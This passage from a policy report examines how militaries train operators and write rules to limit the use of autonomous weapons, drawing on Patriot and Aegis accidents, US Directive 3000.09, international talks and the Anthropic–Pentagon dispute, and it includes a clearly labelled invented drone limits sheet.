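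It can be hard to tell which bias a real accident illustrates. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, and write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Fogarty's inquiry supports a weaker claim, that the crew failed to use good data the system had recorded. That differs from refusing a machine's advice and needs a different remedy, because the large screens did not show the aircraft's altitude and more trust in algorithms would not have changed that.

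The most helpful experiment for setting limits of use would give serving crews a real recognition program that does well in one environment and badly in another, and would switch the scene from the first to the second partway through a session. One group of crews would know only the program's average accuracy, a second would know its accuracy in each environment, and a third would have seen it fail in training. The experimenters would record how long each crew took to notice that the program had become unreliable, and how many wrong attacks the crew approved in the meantime.

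## How operators are trained and told about a system's limits

Crews already operate these systems, so armed forces have to teach them the systems' limits now. An operator needs to know which conditions make a system less reliable, what its failures look like on the display, what it can't sense, and when to stop it or take over.

### Knowing how a system fails

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, argue that besides a list of such facts, operators need a mental model of the system, an understanding of how it works that lets them predict the effects of their own actions. Operators without one manage while everything goes well but often don't know what to do when something goes wrong.

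In the F/A-18 shootdown, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" either didn't know or didn't remember that this would make them fire in automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The Army's board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to call off the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considers hindsight. Operators are unlikely to recognise a false track unless someone has shown them one and taught them what to compare it with, such as a neighbouring battery's radar.

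Operators can't see some failures on the display. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software selects the options that reach a commander. For example, when aircraft are low on fuel and the screen highlights one building, the commander can't weigh the options the software has filtered out. Commanders who use this software need to know what it filters out and how to see those options.

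Knowing when to take over helps operators only if they are still able to do so. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. The driver lacks the time and awareness to deal with it but may still be blamed. A rule for handing back control therefore has to allow for the time a person needs to understand the situation.

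### Drills in place of judgement

Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces much of the system's training problem to its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, and the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode when it first fielded the system in 1984.

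In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews needed the system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people were too slow to control such engagements step by step. The Army came to trust that mode, then cut training and staffed crews with less experienced soldiers. Hawley warned about this kind of reliance in a 1992 paper. After Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

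The board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Drills teach a fixed response to a familiar cue. This works for setting up a launcher, where the steps hardly change, but less well in an air battle, where a friendly jet may look like a missile. Passing drills had nevertheless become the test of whether a crew was ready for duty. Hawley describes such crews as "brittle", like the software, because neither copes well with unusual cases. This brittleness defeats much of the purpose of human approval, because the crew is most likely to fail when the software does.

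Hawley and Mares would keep the drills as a first stage and add a second that builds "adaptive expertise", the ability to notice that a situation is no longer ordinary and work out what to do. Crews would face confusing scenarios with unannounced events, and instructors would explain immediately afterwards why each decision was right or wrong. Replaying the 2003 accidents would not be enough, since the next failure will probably differ. Scenarios also become less useful after about three uses, because trainees recognise them and try to beat the exercise.

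Crews would also train as teams and learn to back one another up, as airline crews do. Hawley and Mares cite research in which such training significantly improved the performance of Army aircrews. It worked as well as keeping the same people together, which is useful because the Army constantly moves its soldiers.

All this takes much longer than the Army allowed. Hawley and Mares compared one American battalion's programme with two other demanding jobs.

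| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot crew member | 180 days for the basic crew certificate, 270 for the highest |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

They also cite the psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that reaching entry-level expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. Even at 40 hours a week, the American soldiers would get only about 1,500 hours in 270 days. But the comparison doesn't include error rates, so it can't show how many mistakes the extra months prevent.

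After 2003, the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees to question how the software had classified a track. In 2017, however, Hawley reported that courses were not substantially longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

Hawley's diagnosis is credible because he watched the training for decades and the Army's own board reached a similar conclusion. But the Tornado's crew might have died even if the Patriot crew had trained for 31 months, because the missile criteria were too broad and radio links were missing. Hawley himself writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that reliable supervision is in many respects unreasonable to expect.

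### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Navy trains its Aegis crews to rely less on automation than the US Army's Patriot crews do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two services. Both systems can track aircraft, identify them and fire without human input, but the services delegate these tasks differently.

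| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic functions | Broad modes for identification and engagement | Separate settings for IFF queries, identification, removing false tracks and firing |
| Guidance and practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even in an autonomous mode |
| Attitude taught | Trust the system | Equipment may fail, and the crew is responsible |

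Separate settings let a crew delegate to the system only the parts of a task that suit the conditions. An Aegis crew could let the system query every aircraft in one area while keeping the decision to fire for itself. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, so operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement.

Choosing a less automatic mode doesn't guarantee more human judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

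Doubting the equipment does not always make a crew cautious, either. In 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the Navy issued a training manual that warns that IFF equipment may be faulty. The manual, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote, then tells sailors that if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume the contact is an enemy. A crew following that advice could distrust its equipment and still shoot down an airliner.

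The comparison can't show which service trains its crews better, because it rests on a few accidents in different wars. Sources also disagree about the Vincennes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use it to illustrate bias against automation. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas instead blames a poor display and too much trust in Aegis.

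### Practising beyond the limits

A simulator can take crews past a system's limits without harming anyone. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop program that teaches Patriot crews to make decisions without teaching them which buttons to press. Soldiers look at a series of radar pictures, choose what to do and select the facts that influenced their choice. The program compares their choices with those of experienced Patriot operators. In the harder scenarios, poor choices lead towards disaster before the soldier gets a chance to reconsider.

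Twenty soldiers tried the program for a little over two hours on average. Their scores averaged 76% in the easiest module and between 42% and 53% in the three hardest. Afterwards they rated their own skills significantly higher in six of eleven areas, but not in countering wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the Tornado shootdown. The trial had no comparison group and no separate skills test before and after, so the soldiers' ratings are the only evidence that they improved.

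Instructors can also introduce faults, such as a false track or a missing IFF reply. The best evidence that this helps comes from the Berlin experiments, in which people who had experienced one kind of failure later checked for that kind more carefully. *Training adaptive teams* describes a related method, perturbation training, which restricts how team members interact during training so that they must find new ways to coordinate. A Patriot instructor could cut a crew's link to headquarters, which would recreate one of the difficulties behind the Tornado shootdown.

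Live trials against an opposing team can expose weaknesses that neither designers nor instructors thought of, as the Marines under the cardboard box did. Drawing on professional experience rather than a controlled comparison, Hawley and Mares credit much of the success of the Army's combat training centres to detailed reviews after each exercise. However, they noted in 2007 that air-defence units did not routinely take part. Trials also do little good if nobody acts on the results, and Patriot batteries had "fired" on friendly aircraft in training before the war.

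Crews also need to practise again after a software update. In 2005 and 2006 Hawley and Mares watched an Army unit learn new Patriot software, written to correct many of the problems found in Iraq. The unit completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives, so an attendance record would have wrongly suggested that it was trained.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe similar problems in civilian transport. Boeing did not adequately tell pilots about new flight-control software on the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators found that the pilots had not responded to the software as Boeing assumed they would. In 2023 Tesla updated the driver-assistance controls in two million cars and gave drivers a written summary they could ignore. A military unit has more authority over its operators than Tesla has over drivers, and can ground a drone until its crew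 has handled the changed behaviour in a simulator.

### An invented one-page statement of limits

Crews also need a short summary of the system's limits to consult before a mission. In the experiments on combat identification aids, people adjusted their reliance on the aid better when they knew how reliable it was in the current conditions. Those experiments gave people a single reliability figure, so they are only indirect evidence that a full page of limits would help.

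The example below uses an invented attack drone and made-up figures. The drone flies at 100 km/h and marks armoured vehicles in its camera image. The operator selects a vehicle and releases the drone, which then flies to that vehicle on its own, even if the radio link fails.

| Condition | Go | Caution: a second person checks the target | Stop: do not release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Open, no snow (300 test attacks, no wrong hits) | Patchy snow (40 test attacks, no wrong hits) | Full snow cover, woods or streets (untested) |
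| Light | Full daylight | First or last hour of daylight | Darkness, fog or smoke |
| Distance at release | Under 300 m | 300–500 m | Over 500 m |
| Other vehicles within 100 m of target | None | Confirmed enemy vehicles only | Any civilian, friendly or unidentified vehicle |
| Camera picture | Steady | Brief breaks | Frozen for more than two seconds |

Two cautions together count as a stop. The rest of the page covers what the table can't.

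| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Signs of failure | The frame around the target jumps to another object, or stays still while the vehicle moves. The confidence figure may remain high. |
| Cannot sense | Whether the vehicle is friendly, a decoy or abandoned; whether its crew is surrendering |
| Breaking off | Press "abort" and steer to the empty ground chosen before launch. This works only while the link holds. |
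| Valid for | Software version 4.2 and crews who have practised with it. Withdraw this page after any update. |

Patchy snow is in the caution column because testers know less about it, even though they saw no errors in 40 attacks. Forty attacks without an error rule out only error rates above about 7%, while 300 rule out rates above about 1%. All 40 took place at short range in full daylight, and the rule on two cautions exists because the testers have no evidence about snow combined with long range or poor light.

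Suppose a crew finds an enemy tank at noon in patchy snow, 450 metres from the drone, with a steady picture and no other vehicles nearby. The ground and distance are both rated caution, so the crew isn't allowed to release. If they fly the drone to within 250 metres, only the ground is still rated caution, and they may release once a second person has checked the target. The drone would then reach the tank in nine seconds instead of 16, leaving less time for a civilian to arrive. But if a jammer near the tank cuts the link at 300 metres, the crew can't get that close and has to give up the attack.

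If each of the five conditions were at caution on a fifth of missions, independently of the others, the two-caution rule would forbid about 26% of missions. Commanders will be tempted to waive the rule, so the page should also list who may waive it. More tests in the most common combinations of cautions would let commanders relax the rule safely.

### Displays and warnings

The interface has to show the crew what the drone is doing at that moment, because a written page can't. Puscas says operators must be able to see the system's status, understand how it behaves, and influence what it does. The display should therefore show the current mode and warn when the system nears conditions it can't handle. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, a message reading "automatic mode: a ready launcher will fire" might have warned the officer what the order would do.

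Some of the engineers Puscas cites argue that simplifying a screen often only hides a system's complexity. A single symbol for "anti-radiation missile" is easy to read, but it doesn't show the crew that a missing IFF reply contributed to the classification. Showing the reasons would help if the crew had time to read them. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system's reasoning can make the system more complicated to operate.

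Operators must also be paying attention when the warning comes. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study Patriot described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Puscas reports that people can't stay alert for that long with little to do, and that they become less ready to take over as a system becomes more reliable. British defence researchers suggest giving operators objects to search for or anomalies to explore. An expert Puscas interviewed stressed that these tasks have to be meaningful, since people soon recognise busywork.

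Too many warnings can be as harmful as too few. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the crew received many alerts in quick succession. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite an analysis that found the alerts made it extremely difficult for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft was stalling.

False warnings add up quickly on long flights. Suppose software on a surveillance drone checks once a minute whether conditions are still within the tested range, and wrongly warns in 1% of checks. On a six-hour flight, its 360 checks will produce an average of 3.6 false warnings. If conditions leave the range on one flight in ten, the crew will see about 36 false warnings for each time this happens, and will probably learn to ignore the software's warnings.

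Engineers could have the software warn only after three bad readings in a row. This would cut false warnings to about one in 2,800 flights if errors were independent, but they often are not, because a dirty lens can give the same wrong reading every minute. Waiting for the third reading would also delay a real warning by two minutes, in which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres. A better design might show a quiet "caution" after the first bad reading and sound an alarm only after the third.

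### Setting conditions before a mission

Some systems act too fast for any display to help, and others do so little for so long that nobody can keep watching. In her chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that commanders instead write an "advance control directive" that authorises certain future actions under stated conditions. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients set out which treatment they want in case they later can't decide for themselves.

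Before signing a directive, the people responsible would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. Engineers would run the simulations at a speed people can follow, slowing down a simulated cyber defence so that commanders could examine each decision, and speeding up a long undersea patrol so that they could see how the vehicle behaves throughout. For a swarm, engineers would run many simulations and show commanders how widely the results varied.

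A unit could use the same technique to rehearse a single mission, flying the planned route in simulation and adding jamming, a late start or an unexpected vehicle. This would help only as far as the simulation matched the real location. A rehearsal of the Minab strike using the same outdated information would still have failed to identify the school.

The main difficulty is the delay between writing a directive and acting on it. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that people who decide in advance know less about the situation than people who decide at the time, but have more time to think, which the latter may not have at all. They recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance while keeping the ability to adjust them. A directive should therefore have an expiry time and list the changes that send the decision back to the commander. Hepworth and colleagues note that a statement of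 commander's intent often already includes constraints, limitations and assumptions, so the directive could fit into existing orders.

The medical comparison is limited because patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas commanders would decide about other people's lives, including those of civilians who have no say. An enemy who learns a directive's conditions can also imitate or avoid them, which an illness cannot do. Devitt presents her idea as a proposal and does not set the legal and ethical limits that each directive would need. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract.

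### Turnover, secrecy and changing software

Even a good course loses much of its value if its graduates soon change jobs. Of the 20 soldiers in the trial by Graves and colleagues, 11 had been in their current post for six months or less. Hawley blames the Army's personnel system for moving Patriot crews before they become fully proficient. Longer postings would probably help more than another week of lessons, but they would disrupt careers that depend on regular moves.

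Practice time is also short, and a full crew is hard to assemble. Emily Anania, a research psychologist at a US Navy training centre, and others have proposed simulated crew members so that an operator can practise alone. However, a simulated colleague may not make the mistakes or raise the doubts that a real one would.

Secrecy restricts what instructors can tell trainees. Graves and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their scenarios in a fictional war in the southeastern United States and using only public information about weapons. Soldiers still found the training useful, but some wanted more current information about threats. Trainees can learn from unclassified scenarios how to question a track, but not the exact conditions in which the real software fails. The people at risk may also belong to another service or country, as the Tornado's crew did, and may need to know some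 of the software's limits too.

Operators far from the system can't feel the wind or see smoke outside the camera's field of view. Puscas notes that everything they perceive comes through the interface, so they can follow a rule to stop in smoke only if a sensor or someone near the system can report it.

The hardest problem may be that software changes faster than courses. If developers update a drone every three weeks, they will release about 13 versions during a 270-day programme. Courses would do better to focus on what changes slowly, such as what a camera can't see, and cover the rest in a short practice session with each version.

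Learned software also makes some of Hawley's advice harder to follow. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, points out that engineers can trace why older systems such as Patriot and Aegis reacted as they did, but can't do this in the same way for software that is trained instead of programmed. Patriot operators can learn the rules by which the software classifies a missile, while operators of a learned system have no comparable rules to study and have to rely more on test results for each condition.

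As of December 2026, no armed force appears to have published results showing whether a course given in 2025 or 2026 taught operators to recognise a system's limits. The West Point survey of May 2025 measured how cadets used advice from an AI, but did not test a course. Armed forces could collect better evidence from ordinary simulator sessions by recording how many crews stop in time when a scenario crosses a limit, and how many stop when they don't need to. They would need to measure this before the course, just after it and six months later.

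## Rules that set and enforce limits of use

An operator may have orders to use a system in conditions where she knows it becomes unreliable. Rules determine whether she must stop, who can overrule her and what happens if someone ignores the limit. No treaty yet sets such rules specifically for autonomous weapons, so most are policies that armed forces write for themselves.

### The American directive

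The U.S. Department of Defense requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to its intended time, area and other constraints, and will stop or request operator input when it can't. The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to an American drone that steers itself towards a vehicle its pilot has marked.

The directive sets no maximum area or time. Those limits come from the commander's intentions, which the directive doesn't require anyone to write down. If an order gives the hypothetical radar-hunting munition 30 minutes and a square of 25 square kilometres, engineers can check that it breaks off its attack at those limits. If the order is to suppress air defences near the coast, they have no specific limits to test, and after an accident an investigator would have to work out what the commander intended. The directive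 also gives no figure for "sufficient confidence" and leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to later research.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they check, among other things, that crews have adequate training and that someone is monitoring for changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures.

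A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs so substantially from the original that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive lists five kinds of difference, illustrated here with the invented munition.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | An update makes the seeker accept weaker signals |
| Intended missions | The munition now escorts aircraft instead of guarding a border |
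| Intended environments | It will fly over ports as well as open ground |
| Intended targets | The target profile gains a second radar model |
| Expected countermeasures | The enemy has started to use decoy transmitters |

This passage comes close to listing the ways a context mismatch can arise, and it is the most useful part of the directive on limits of use. Its weakness is that the directive doesn't define "substantially". Small updates must be tested to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features, but they don't go back to the senior officials, and their effects add up. Suppose each update changes the munition's outputs on a random 5% of a fixed set of test signals. After 13 updates, about 49% of the outputs will have changed at least once. The directive compares the new weapon with the one that officials approved, so cumulative change should count, but it can only be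 measured if someone keeps the approved version and runs the same tests on both.

It is also unclear whether the new review, which applies to "modified versions" and variants, covers an unaltered munition sent to a port. Officers could disagree about whether the new environment counts as a modification when the code is the same.

Other clauses partly fill this gap. The armed services must watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. Combatant commanders must use weapons in a manner "consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training", doctrine and approval. This makes test conditions limits of use, because a commander who sends the munition somewhere unlike anything in its test record breaks the policy even if no new review was due. But the limit is only as precise as the test record. If the record describes the conditions as "varied terrain",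 almost any place could fit.

The services must certify that operators have had instruction in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also maintain training that ensures operators and commanders understand the limitations of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The directive does not set a pass mark or an interval for retesting. Under this wording, the services could arguably have certified the Army unit that Hawley and Mares watched, which completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives.

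### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review, although they still need testing, training and a legal review.

| Exempt weapons | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | They have no mode meant to work autonomously |
| Local defence of staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships | An operator supervises, the targets are equipment, and the attack is very fast or very large |
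| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | An operator supervises and the targets are equipment |
| Weapons using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jammers | The targets are equipment |

A Patriot battery that guards a base in automatic mode would probably fall in the second group. Such weapons have a narrow task, a supervisor and very little time to respond, which are good reasons to treat them more leniently. But the Tornado shootdown was also an air-defence accident. The exemption is based on how the weapon is meant to work rather than on how often it will mistake one object for another.

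Combatant commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in any way that falls outside the exempt groups. Without that approval, a ship's crew can't let a gun that defends against missiles search for trucks along a coast road.

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that isn't a weapon system. Software that proposes targets for staff to approve can therefore fall outside it, unless the Department treats that software as part of a weapon. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want to close this gap.

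The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to report it. The waiver covers only the review, so weapons must still be used in ways consistent with their design and testing. This limits the harm a waiver can do, although a weapon rushed into service is likely to have had limited testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for keeping the waiver and leaving key terms ambiguous when it revised the policy.

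### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it also requires the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year, and it rescinds a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security. Without this requirement, the directive could have stood for up to ten years. Yearly review suits software much better, but if the rules change each year, the courses that teach them will have to change too.

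An update could tighten the policy or loosen it. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, an online military publication, the memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders at every level personally accountable. The memorandum also aims to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, singled out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later.

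In the letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), Gallego argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that either could lead to the United States losing access to bases and airspace in allied countries. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze these risks. His six questions included whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons has staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

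The letter's most original point is about enemy manipulation. Most tests measure whether decoys make a weapon miss, but Gallego is concerned about an opponent who wants the weapon to hit and chooses the victim for political effect. However, the letter gives no example of a host country withdrawing access after an incident with an autonomous weapon. Britain stayed in the coalition after an American Patriot killed two of its airmen in 2003. The risk is plausible, but probably greater in a country where the American presence is already unpopular.

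The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 no revised directive appears to be public. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes an argument in Washington over what the revision should contain. The Department may have finished a revision without releasing it, but the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. It would also require a way for operators to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It also urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so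 its supporters evidently considered wide use compatible with firm rules.

The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the kind of figures missing from the Patriot inquiries and the reports from Ukraine. To be useful, it would also need to record the number of uses, because ten near misses in 50 flights call for much stricter limits than ten in 50,000.

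The draft would also make the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If money for trials fell by that much, testers could afford to test only 24 of the 72 combinations of conditions in the earlier example, and the weapon would need correspondingly narrower limits.

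Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the Senate proposals leave important gaps in civilian protection. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October to include robust limits in the final bill. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. This text may differ from the June draft, which shows what one committee wanted.

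### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

Other Western policies share much of the American approach. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use contain nearly the same language, as does the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration adds that personnel should understand a system's limitations well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

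Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI, focuses more on who is responsible. It requires parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and to assess ethical risks. It implements five British principles, including one that requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. Britain also says it won't field weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

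All four documents connect testing to defined uses. They differ more in what happens when someone goes beyond those uses. The American directive is a direct order to commanders, and British policy binds the ministry's staff. NATO relies on each member to carry out its principles. The Political Declaration isn't legally binding, so a state that ignored it would face criticism at most. A state could also endorse it sincerely and still define a use as broadly as "attacking enemy vehicles".

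### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They have agreed no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, but in 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give operators appropriate training and instructions. A good specification covers nearly the same items. However, the phrase "when necessary" leaves each state to decide when a limit applies, and the group set no numerical limits.

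At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

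The ICRC, which had wanted a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. Among European governments, Austria has campaigned for a treaty, while France and Germany have backed a two-tier approach that would prohibit weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulate the others.

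The convention works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block any text. Governments that want stronger rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did in the 1990s when they banned anti-personnel mines. That ban made most of its members give up a weapon they owned, but Russia and the United States never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. Binding rules last better when governments believe they can keep them without weakening their defence.

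Checking compliance would also be harder than with mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may have different limits in their software, and an operator could change those limits minutes after the inspector leaves. A treaty could instead require states to keep tamper-resistant records of each attack, including the limits on area, time and target profile that applied. States are unlikely to show such records to an enemy during a war, but they might show them afterwards to an investigator, or to an ally whose aircraft they had shot down.

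### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies have also tried to set limits of use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

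The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

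Makers have a good claim to set some limits because they know what went into a system and where it failed in their own tests. A limit in a contract is also one of the few that a commander can't waive alone. Armed forces have a strong case for setting limits too, because they answer to an elected government, know the mission, and can't plan a campaign around software that its supplier might alter or withdraw halfway through.

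Part of the conflict comes from treating different kinds of limit alike. A rule against using a model to select targets because it makes too many errors is a technical limit, which could be lifted if test results improved. An objection to mass surveillance is moral and legal, so better test results would not resolve it. Aircraft makers routinely set technical limits, such as a maximum load, without claiming a say in where an air force flies. The maker of a model is also well placed to set technical limits. It has a much weaker claim to decide which lawful missions a government may carry out, although it can decline to sell the model.

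A contract can also restrict how the Pentagon uses a model without giving the maker the power to change it or switch it off. The Pentagon could run a fixed version on its own computers, which would remove much of the risk of interference and ensure that the version in use is the one that was tested. But the maker could then no longer correct faults quickly.

Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, write that the June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The rule is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Small Wars Journal adds that contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

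These rules may discourage suppliers from stating the conditions in which their products fail. A warning such as "do not use in snow" could look like an attempt to restrict the government, so a cautious company might leave it out. The Pentagon needs such warnings because its own directive tells commanders to use weapons consistently with their design. A revised directive could protect suppliers who give these warnings and treat them as technical information instead of a refusal to cooperate.

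### What tight limits cost

Tight limits restrict what a force can do in battle. As in the invented examples, a smaller search finds fewer targets, and a cautious rule on release rules out some missions. An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them by parking beside a protected building or staying just outside the permitted area. Rules can also slow a force down. If a senior review took three months, a drone updated every three weeks would have gone through four more versions before officials approved the first.

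The military disadvantage of a tight limit depends largely on how quickly someone can authorise an exception. Suppose enemy missile launchers stay in view for ten minutes on average, and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a launcher is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/10). A commander who waits one minute for an answer will lose about 10% of these targets, and one who waits 15 minutes will lose 78%. A force can therefore keep a tight limit and lose few targets if it names an officer who can lift the limit and gives the crew a working link to that officer. It will lose many more where jamming cuts the link.

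Loose limits also have military drawbacks. Soldiers who have seen a weapon hit the wrong target may stop using it where it works well, much as Patriot crews kept their batteries on standby after the Tornado shootdown.

Vague limits are hard to enforce because it is often unclear whether someone has broken them. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, although it has been the central phrase of American policy since the first directive. If a drone pilot approves 40 targets in an hour, two honest investigators could disagree about whether she used an appropriate level of judgment. A numerical limit, such as a maximum of 500 metres for releasing the drone, would leave them little room to disagree about whether she had broken it.

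Flexible wording makes sense in a directive that covers every weapon, because no single figure suits both a ship's gun and a loitering munition, but the orders for one weapon on one mission can be exact. Limits can also be exact without being tight. A search area of 400 square kilometres for two hours is very loose, but engineers can program it, an operator can see when the drone crosses the line, and a superior can ask why the commander chose such a large area.

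Enforceable limits can provide most of their benefit even if some of them are loose. The directive could require commanders to set and record their own limits on target type, area, time and number of engagements before activating an autonomous weapon. This would take a few minutes and would rarely prevent an attack that the commander had thought through. The limits could stay secret during the war so that the enemy couldn't exploit them. However, people may treat anything within exact limits as permitted. The commander must still call off an attack inside the recorded area if a school bus drives up to the target.

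### How far practice follows the rules

A written rule is good evidence of who is responsible for a decision and what that person must check, but weak evidence that the checks happen. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cites a Congressional Research Service report which found that as of 2019, seven years after the first directive, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Perhaps every weapon fell under an exemption, or the reviews were secret, or programme managers avoided autonomous designs to escape the paperwork. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and there isn't enough public information to tell which is right. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

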